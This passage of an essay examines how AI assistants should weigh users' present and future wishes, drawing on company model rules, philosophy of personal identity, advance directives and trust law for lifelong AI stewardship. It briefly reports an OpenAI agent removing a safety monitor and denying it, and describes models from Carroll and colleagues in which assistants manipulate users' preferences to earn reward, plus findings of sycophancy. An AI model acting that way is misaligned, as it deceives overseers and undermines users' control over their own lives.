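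The assistant has to judge how far past month 12 to look. The tax bill is close, certain and large compared with her savings. But without the withdrawal, the $5,000 might grow to about $21,600 over thirty years at 5% a year, which she may have overlooked. If she is still deciding whether to withdraw the money, she would probably want to know this. If she spent it months ago, mentioning it may only upset her. The five considerations and the passages that Mowshowitz quotes are compatible with either mentioning the lost growth or leaving it out.

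### A user who has heard the consequences and refuses

If she replies that she knows about the bill, will deal with it when it comes and wants to spend $1,000 a month, both companies' rules favor doing as she asks. Claude can voice its concern but should respect her decision, as in the example of the bug. Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position similarly, saying the model should warn people and then let them go ahead. The assistant should also prepare this budget as carefully as it would have prepared the one it preferred.

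It is less clear whether the assistant should ever mention the bill again. In month 9, she might ask for help booking a $600 trip with money that could have paid part of the bill. Under OpenAI's memory rules, her refusal in one conversation does not automatically become a lasting preference, but a model also shouldn't bring something up just because it remembers it. A reminder would be reasonable if the facts had changed, for example if the bill had grown to $2,500, but repeating the original warning each time she spent money would be nagging.

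Higher stakes make this case harder. Askell and colleagues say it is difficult to decide how much latitude to give users, because Claude has to balance wellbeing and possible harm against autonomy and the risk of being too paternalistic. They are particularly unsure how much weight to give a user's claim to autonomy when making it takes no effort. In the budget case, the harm is a $1,500 debt that falls on her alone, so Claude has little reason to press her. It would have more reason to press her if she wanted to save money by skipping medication for a year.

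### A user who asked to be held to a plan and now objects

On Sunday, the retraining user tells her assistant to refuse if she tries to cancel Thursday's study session at the last minute. On Thursday evening, she tells it to cancel the session. Neither the five considerations nor the quoted parts of the Spec settle which instruction the assistant should follow.

Respect for autonomy supports both instructions, since she gave both and both concern her own life. OpenAI's rule that explicit instructions override inferred preferences doesn't decide between them either, because both are explicit. The warning about predictions applies less than usual, since she made a decision on Sunday and the assistant didn't have to guess it.

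The most defensible response is probably to remind her of what she asked for and why, ask what has changed, and cancel the session if she still wants to. OpenAI's guidance supports the reminder. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, a user might recognise on reflection that a choice which seems harder in the moment "better serves their deeper commitments". The argument for cancelling if she insists is that she knows whether she is tempted by a free evening or has a sick child at home, while the assistant can't easily tell.

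This response has a drawback for a sophisticated planner, who may have asked for a refusal because she knew a reminder wouldn't be enough. One compromise is to agree on a short delay in advance. If she said on Sunday, "Make me wait an hour before you cancel," the assistant could do that and still leave the final decision to her.

Anthropic lets operators, its term for businesses that build products on Claude, restrict Claude's default behavior toward users. Claude should generally follow an operator's instruction if there is a plausible and legitimate business reason for it, although users have some protections that operators can't remove. A savings app could therefore tell Claude to release locked money only after a day's wait, and customers who chose the app for that feature would have little reason to object. OpenAI also lets developers direct their own applications within the limits it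 sets.

Operators can also choose a horizon for their customers. A pension company might tell Claude to plan thirty years ahead for everyone. Claude would probably comply, because the instruction has an obvious business reason and looks harmless. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to assume that users may not be able to see an operator's instructions. A customer who can't see them might mistake the company's horizon for neutral advice.

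### Criticism of the rules, and whether models follow them

Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the previous version, which he calls a solid document. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that so many reasons support the same answer that the example doesn't teach a model what to do when reasons conflict. That seems true of the examples that bear on time horizons. Almost anyone would want a pause before sending an angry email, or a check when a payee's bank details change. Harder cases include a calm user who simply cares more about this year than next, and the user whose wishes on Sunday and Thursday conflict.

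Claude's constitution has a related weakness. Its coding examples show Claude how to report a problem, but not how to tell whether a user's preference for the near future is a problem. A programmer would agree that a bug is a mistake, but planning over a short horizon may not be a mistake.

Mowshowitz also objects to OpenAI making control of side effects a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. The previous version put it at the highest level. The change matters for an assistant that prepares far ahead, because opening accounts or sharing data for year two can have effects that the user didn't foresee when she gave it broad permission to act.

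Anthropic warns in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the document's ideals. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. A week before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

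*SpecEval* (2025), an older study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, also reports significant gaps. It cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which the Spec prohibited. In August 2025, OpenAI described using a model to rank answers by how well they followed the Spec. GPT-5's rankings broadly agreed with the public's views, but OpenAI called the Spec "inherently underspecified" and warned that the results would depend partly on which model interpreted it. Two models trying to follow the same rules could therefore disagree about whether to mention a bill in month 14.

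None of this evidence concerns planning horizons. The closest is Rios-Sialer and colleagues' finding that some Claude models' default choices depended on the order of the options. Under either company's rules, that order would not be a reason to plan further ahead. However, the prompts asked for a choice, so the models had little opportunity to ask about the user's horizon.

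## Requests for lifelong or open-ended stewardship

Some users may want stewardship from an assistant, meaning the continuing management of their affairs under a long or open-ended mandate. A 35-year-old might tell hers, "Look after my finances, health and plans for the rest of my life, and don't let me spend my retirement savings early." She has consented to the long horizon by asking for it. But at 55 she may want different things, and it isn't obvious that she can consent now on behalf of the person she will be then.

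Her consent also covers less than it seems to. At 35 she can't foresee which jobs, illnesses and relatives she will have to deal with, so she can't say what the assistant should do about them. Even "the rest of my life" leaves the terminal value open, since it doesn't specify how much she wants to leave to other people when she dies.

Suppose she asks at 55 for $200,000 of her savings to open a restaurant. She may be acting on impulse, she may have wanted a restaurant for years, or she may be ill in a way that affects her judgment. Whether the assistant should refuse depends on which of these is true.

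### A promise to hold someone to his ideals

*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) examines a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* that resembles her request. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

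Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit approves of the wife's refusal because she made her promise to the young socialist, and on his view the middle-aged man's psychological connection to that earlier self is too weak for him to release her. If Parfit is right, an assistant could treat the 35-year-old's instruction as a promise to someone who no longer exists, and keep the savings locked.

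Beck replies that if the older man is too different from the younger one to release the wife, the younger man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. The same applies to the savings. If the 55-year-old is the same person as the 35-year-old, she can withdraw her own instruction, and if she is someone else, the 35-year-old had no right to lock up her money, much of which she earned after 35.

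Parfit could answer that psychological connection comes in degrees. Beck accepts this, but points out that it complicates the wife's position too. Her husband still has many of his memories, traits and projects, so he should keep some power to release her. She has also changed in twenty years, which should weaken her commitment. Beck also argues that if the young socialist no longer exists, she is his widow, and the document gave his wife the power to revoke it. If promises worked this way, hardly anyone could make a long-term commitment. Since people do sign thirty-year mortgages, it seems safer to treat the user as one person whose views have changed.

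The example may also be persuasive because the peasants need the land, which has nothing to do with earlier and later selves. If a young aristocrat had made his wife promise to withhold the land from the peasants, and he later became a socialist, fewer readers would want her to keep the promise. In the user's case, nobody else depends on the savings staying locked.

*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) discusses "resolute choice", the view that a person should pick the plan that best fits her present preferences and then follow it to the letter. Pettigrew objects that once she can choose a plan for her whole life, this view would forbid her ever to act on new preferences. Until now, most people have had no way to enforce such a plan on themselves, but a lifelong steward with control of their accounts could enforce it.

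### Giving each self a weight

The user might instead give her later wishes some influence from the start. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes treating a person as a series of selves and scoring each option by a weighted average of how much each self would value the life that results:

V = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the value the first self gives the outcome, α₁ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The average applies only to values. For questions of fact, such as how likely a restaurant is to fail, the person uses her current beliefs.

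Pettigrew gives the example of Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She doesn't much like the conformity of police work, but she knows that people who join the police tend to come to value it. Suppose her past and present selves rate a police career at 2, her later self would rate it at 18 after joining the police, and all her selves would rate conservation at 6. If the later self's rating has weight w and the other selves' ratings share the rest, police work scores 2(1 − w) + 18w, which exceeds conservation's 6 only if w is above one-quarter.

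Another of his characters, Fernando, can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to sign it now, but expects that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. The values below are invented.

| | Value to Fernando now | Value to Fernando at retirement | Total if his later self has weight 0.25 | Total if his later self has weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
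| Sign the binding agreement | 10 | 4 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Keep the choice open | 6 | 12 | 7.5 | 9 |

Fernando should sign if his later self has a weight below one-third. Pettigrew suggests that a self should get more weight if it shares more memories, beliefs and values with the present one, or if the person has benefited from its sacrifices. Fernando's later self disagrees with him about charity, so it gets less weight, and Pettigrew concludes that Fernando should sign.

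This rule gives a later self less influence the more strongly it disagrees. Pettigrew considers that an advantage, because otherwise a future Fernando with extreme enough wishes would always determine the decision. If he came to value keeping the choice open at 40 instead of 12, for example, he should sign only if that self's weight were below 0.1. But the rule is worrying for a steward, because the later self would be least protected when the arrangement suited it worst.

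The formula also can't settle a dispute between the two selves. At retirement, Fernando is the present self and can give most of the weight to his views at that age. If that weight is 0.75, keeping the choice open scores 10.5 and the agreement scores 5.5. So by the same method, he should bind himself now and escape later if he can. Pettigrew compares the self at any given time to a company's chief executive, a role that passes to each self in turn. A new chief executive inherits the company's contracts but can usually dismiss its staff, which suggests that the 55-year-old should be able to dismiss her steward.

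### When the later self cannot decide

The case for following earlier instructions is stronger when someone is temporarily unable to make decisions. In psychiatry, people sometimes write a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract because Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Someone with bipolar disorder might write, while well, that doctors should treat her during a future manic episode even if she refuses.

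Such a directive is much narrower than lifelong stewardship. It can name the symptoms and the treatment, it applies only during an episode, and she can rewrite it once she recovers. She has usually been through earlier episodes, so she knows what she is guarding against. The main danger is that someone mistakes an unusual but competent decision for a symptom. If the user stops sleeping and starts spending heavily, a steward could follow a narrow directive to delay large purchases and call a named friend. But the steward shouldn't judge whether she is competent to dismiss it.

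Dementia is harder because the person may never recover the ability to revise her instructions. *Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) describes the case of Margo, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed in 1993. Margo has advanced dementia but eats heartily and happily looks at the same magazines for hours. Years earlier, she made clear that she wouldn't want her life extended in this condition. If she gets pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure, her doctors have to choose between her earlier wishes and her present happiness.

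Dworkin gives priority to the earlier wishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, he thinks the earlier Margo has authority because only she could run her life according to her own convictions. A person's earlier wishes take priority only if the person has lost the capacity for autonomy altogether, not just the ability to make one complex medical decision.

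Agnieszka Jaworska sets a different threshold. Someone with moderate Alzheimer's may be too confused to organise her life but still care deeply about her family. Jaworska thinks that a person who can still value things keeps her authority, and that others should help her act on those values. The encyclopedia also describes a more basic objection to Dworkin, which is that a decision made now can affect only the present and future, so it is unclear why past interests should control it.

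Rebecca Dresser argues for limits on advance directives. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she holds that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that people often overestimate how bad an illness or injury will be for them, and that many patients adapt to lives they would once have rejected. A patient may also have forgotten the values behind her directive.

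*Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* replies that people often make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, so overruling Margo for that reason would be paternalistic. That is fair for ordinary uncertainty, but Dresser's evidence is of a predictable error in one direction, which is a better reason for doubt. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* cites another reply, Nancy Rhoden's 1990 argument that attending only to the patient's present self would treat her as if she had never been competent.

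A steward could face the same dispute over money. Suppose a user at 35 instructs it to sell her house if she develops dementia and pay for the cheapest decent care, so that her children inherit more. At 80 she has dementia and spends happy days in her garden. Dworkin's view supports selling the house, while Dresser's supports keeping it, at least while she can afford it. A sale would be hard to reverse, so a person who can visit her should make that decision.

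Neither view supports an assistant holding a healthy 55-year-old to what she said at 35. Even Dworkin gives the earlier self control only after the later one has lost the capacity for autonomy. If the user still has that capacity when she asks for the $200,000, the assistant should give her a reminder and then release the money if she still wants it, as with the canceled study session.

The usual legal order for making decisions on behalf of patients who were once competent could guide a steward. According to the encyclopedia, a decision-maker first follows the patient's written directive. If there is none, they try to work out what the patient would have chosen, based on her past decisions and values. If that is impossible, they ask what would be good for her in general. A steward that followed this order would use its own view of a good life only as a last resort.

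### What the law requires of long-term agents

In US law, an agent's authority to act for someone ends when that person dies. Control of the estate then passes to an executor or administrator, who answers to the heirs and usually to a court. The rule stops an agent from spending money that now belongs to other people. An AI steward can follow it only if it finds out about the death. Otherwise it could go on paying subscriptions and trading shares for months. The user could name someone to report her death to the steward, which would then stop all discretionary spending and give its records to the executor.

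Traditionally, an agent's authority also ended if the person became incapacitated, because she could no longer supervise or dismiss the agent. But this removed the agent just when she needed one most. The durable power of attorney solves this by letting someone choose an agent whose authority continues after she loses capacity. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many US states have adopted, the agent must follow her reasonable expectations as far as the agent knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. The agent can't give away large sums or change who inherits from her unless the document expressly allows it.

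Software can easily apply limits of that kind. An assistant could require separate permission for gifts, house sales and changes to a will, however broad its general mandate. But it would not have the legal status of an agent, since the law generally treats a program as a tool of the people who use it. A user who wants help to continue after she loses capacity should therefore give a durable power of attorney to a person, who could then use the assistant.

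Trusts can last even longer, because a trustee can manage property for several people over decades. For example, one person may receive the income now and another the remaining property later. Benthall and Shekman describe a duty of impartiality that applies when beneficiaries' interests conflict. The trustee doesn't have to treat them equally, but must not be swayed by self-interest or favoritism. This duty is a useful model for balancing the interests of the user at 35 against her interests at 80. It would forbid a steward from favoring a plan because it kept her paying for the service. But a later beneficiary of a trust is a separate person who can take the trustee to court. The 80-year-old can't object until she is 80, when the money may already be gone.

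The standards for trustees have also changed. Benthall and Shekman trace one standard to the 1830 case *Harvard College v. Amory*, after which trustees were expected to put regular income ahead of speculative gains. Modern rules instead follow portfolio theory, so trustees assess each investment as part of the whole portfolio. A steward that followed the best advice of 2026 for fifty years might serve its user badly, so a long mandate should specify how the steward will update its methods and who will approve the changes.

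Guardianship is for people who have lost capacity without making adequate arrangements. A court appoints the guardian, may require regular reports, and can limit or end the guardian's powers. This oversight is meant to provide an independent check on someone who has a great deal of control over another person. Software could make the reports much easier to produce, because it can record every transaction and the reason for it. But a summary written by the steward is not an independent check, so the reviewer needs access to the bank's records.

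All these safeguards depend partly on penalties. Trustees who steal can lose their money, their reputation and sometimes their freedom, but these losses wouldn't deter a program. Benthall and Shekman therefore place the duties on the people or companies that operate an AI system. They argue that these duties are most useful where a contract can't specify everything in advance, because a court can review the agent's conduct afterwards. A lifelong mandate fits that description well, though as of 2023, when they wrote, the law had not settled which AI services owe such duties.

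### A steward that changes the person it serves

An AI steward could talk to its user every day and affect what she wants, whereas a human trustee may see a beneficiary only once a year. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that calming her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be content with an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the first request.

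Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give such an assistant, and find problems with all of them. The table shows six.

| What the assistant tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | It may change her early on so that she is easier to please later |
| Her preferences at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if she finally approves |
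| Her preferences at the start | It may hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| The preferences she would have developed without it | It can't help her improve on them |
| One set of preferences that someone has judged correct | Someone has to decide which set that is |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have | Often, only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

The other two objectives are to avoid any influence on her preferences and to look only one step ahead. The first may leave the assistant with almost nothing it can do. The second can still encourage harmful influence, such as clickbait that pleases people immediately and disappoints them later.

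A long horizon can make it more rewarding for a system to influence a person. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who rates each later exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the system breaks even after two steps and is ahead by 3,800 after 40. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple class of problems in which a person can change permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average, then over a long enough horizon, a system that tries to satisfy her preferences at each moment will always do best by changing her.

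Holding a person to her first wishes can also harm her. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will dislike the life. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he rated every later step at −10. A lifelong steward that treated the 35-year-old's plan as final could likewise keep her in a life she dislikes.

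Because these are small mathematical models, they don't measure how often real assistants influence people in this way, but they show that a developer can't remove the problem just by choosing a horizon. A longer horizon gives the system more ways to influence the user and more time to benefit from it, but it can also reveal harms that a shorter one hides, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait.

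Asking the user afterwards whether she is glad doesn't solve the problem either. Pettigrew (2021) imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant person into adopting a child. The new parent comes to love the child, learns what the government did and is glad of it. The government's action therefore passes Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges, which is whether people approve "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) explains that people in such cases approve only because the nudge changed their values.

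One partial answer is to let the steward act unasked only when the user would prefer the result to inaction under both her old and her new preferences. Carroll and colleagues call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if it meets this condition for every set of preferences the person could come to have. Paying the electricity bill on time would probably qualify, but gradually persuading her to care less about her career would not. If she wants help changing her habits, the steward should first ask which changes she would welcome and keep her answer for later reviews.

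### Whether the user could take back control

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of AI weakening people's control over their lives in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They searched for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, hand their moral judgments to the AI, or act against their own values. Claude models classified the conversations, and more than 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

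Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks were much more common in the areas a lifelong steward would handle, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

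Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018%, they had taken actions that did not fit their values. Some regretted sending messages that the AI had written for them, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the AI. Most of those who had acted on false beliefs still held them, so a steward couldn't rely on its user to notice when something had gone wrong.

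In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risks received more approval than average. So a company that renewed a steward's mandate whenever its user was satisfied could be rewarding the conversations that weakened her control. These risks also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The mix of people who gave feedback may have changed, for example.

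The most dependent users consulted Claude about almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Some were distressed at the thought of reaching a message limit. Since the study looked at single conversations, it can't show whether using Claude made these people dependent or whether people who were already struggling relied on it more. The conversations also weren't with stewards that managed someone's affairs for years.

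People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The user may likewise lose little if she forgets how to fill in a tax return. But to replace a steward, she must be able to judge its work, and she or someone she trusts must be able to take over. Denton and colleagues point out that people need expertise to supervise AI well, and that relying on AI can erode that expertise. One precaution would be for her to run her own finances for a month each year, using the steward's records but not its advice, so that she discovers any problem while she can still fix it.

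She may also have to take over because the steward has changed or disappeared. A forty-year mandate would outlast any current model many times over, and a new model might interpret her instructions differently. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude followed written instructions over past choices more often than GPT-5.4 did. Switching models could therefore change how much weight an instruction she wrote at 35 has against her later behavior, even if she had changed nothing. Beck's point about the Russian's wife also applies here, since it is unclear why one model's promise should bind its replacement. The company should make the commitment instead, keep the instructions in a form she can read, and test each new model on her past decisions before it takes over.

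The company may not last either. If it had a 2% chance each year of closing or withdrawing the service, the chance that the service would still be available after forty years would be 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The company could also raise its prices or change how it uses her data. A user who can't manage without the steward would find it hard to refuse the new terms, so she should keep her money in ordinary accounts in her own name and a complete copy of the steward's records elsewhere.

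### Ways to limit a lifelong mandate

A developer could limit a steward's mandate in several ways, but each limit makes it easier for the user to escape a plan she wanted to be held to.

| Design | What it protects against | What it costs a user who wanted to be bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term with renewal | A mandate that continues only because nobody has thought about it | She can escape by letting it lapse |
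| Review at life events | Old instructions that no longer fit her life | A divorce or bereavement reopens the plan when she may be least calm |
| Standing right to revoke | A steward that she can't dismiss | She can cancel the plan as soon as she is tempted |
| Cap on the resources it holds | Large losses from mistakes, theft or the company's failure | She can spend everything above the cap |
| Named human successor | Her death or incapacity, or the loss of the service | The successor may give in to her, or may not share her aims |

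The savings experiments suggest that people tend to stay in arrangements they have stopped thinking about, so automatic renewal would protect her very little. But if the steward stopped all work whenever she forgot to renew, she could miss an insurance payment. When she doesn't answer, it would be better for the steward to keep paying essential bills for a few months, make no new commitments and contact her successor.

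Life events can be good times to review a long-term plan because they change what the user needs. A steward with a thirty-year plan should look at it again if the user has a child, becomes seriously ill or loses her job. To reduce the risk of a decision made in distress, it could deal with urgent matters at once and leave the long-term plan for a second conversation some weeks later.

A notice period can preserve some of a plan's binding force without taking away the user's right to revoke it. The user with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.87 values $100,000 in ten years at about $14,900, so she will cancel the plan if she can have $20,000 today instead. If cancelling takes a month, present bias reduces the value of both payments. The $20,000 is then worth about $11,900 to her, and she keeps the plan. This works only if the period she treats as the present is shorter than a month.

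The same delay does little to stop someone whose views have really changed. Suppose she no longer has any present bias, but now discounts the future by a factor of 0.80 a year because she cares more about the next few years. She values the later payment at about $10,700 and the $20,000 in a month at about $19,600, so she gives notice and takes the money. A notice period therefore protects her from impulses while letting her change her mind. It should have an exception for emergencies, and someone other than the steward should decide what counts as one.

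A revocable mandate would not satisfy a user who, like the young Russian, wants protection against a lasting change in values. She could put some of her money into an irrevocable trust with a human or corporate trustee. She couldn't change its terms on her own, and a court could enforce them. She would have to decide how much to give up while she still has the money, and she might badly need it at 55. The assistant can explain these risks and help her find a lawyer, but it should not become the trustee. If the rest of her money stays under a mandate she can revoke, a mistake at 35 will cost her only what she put in the trust.
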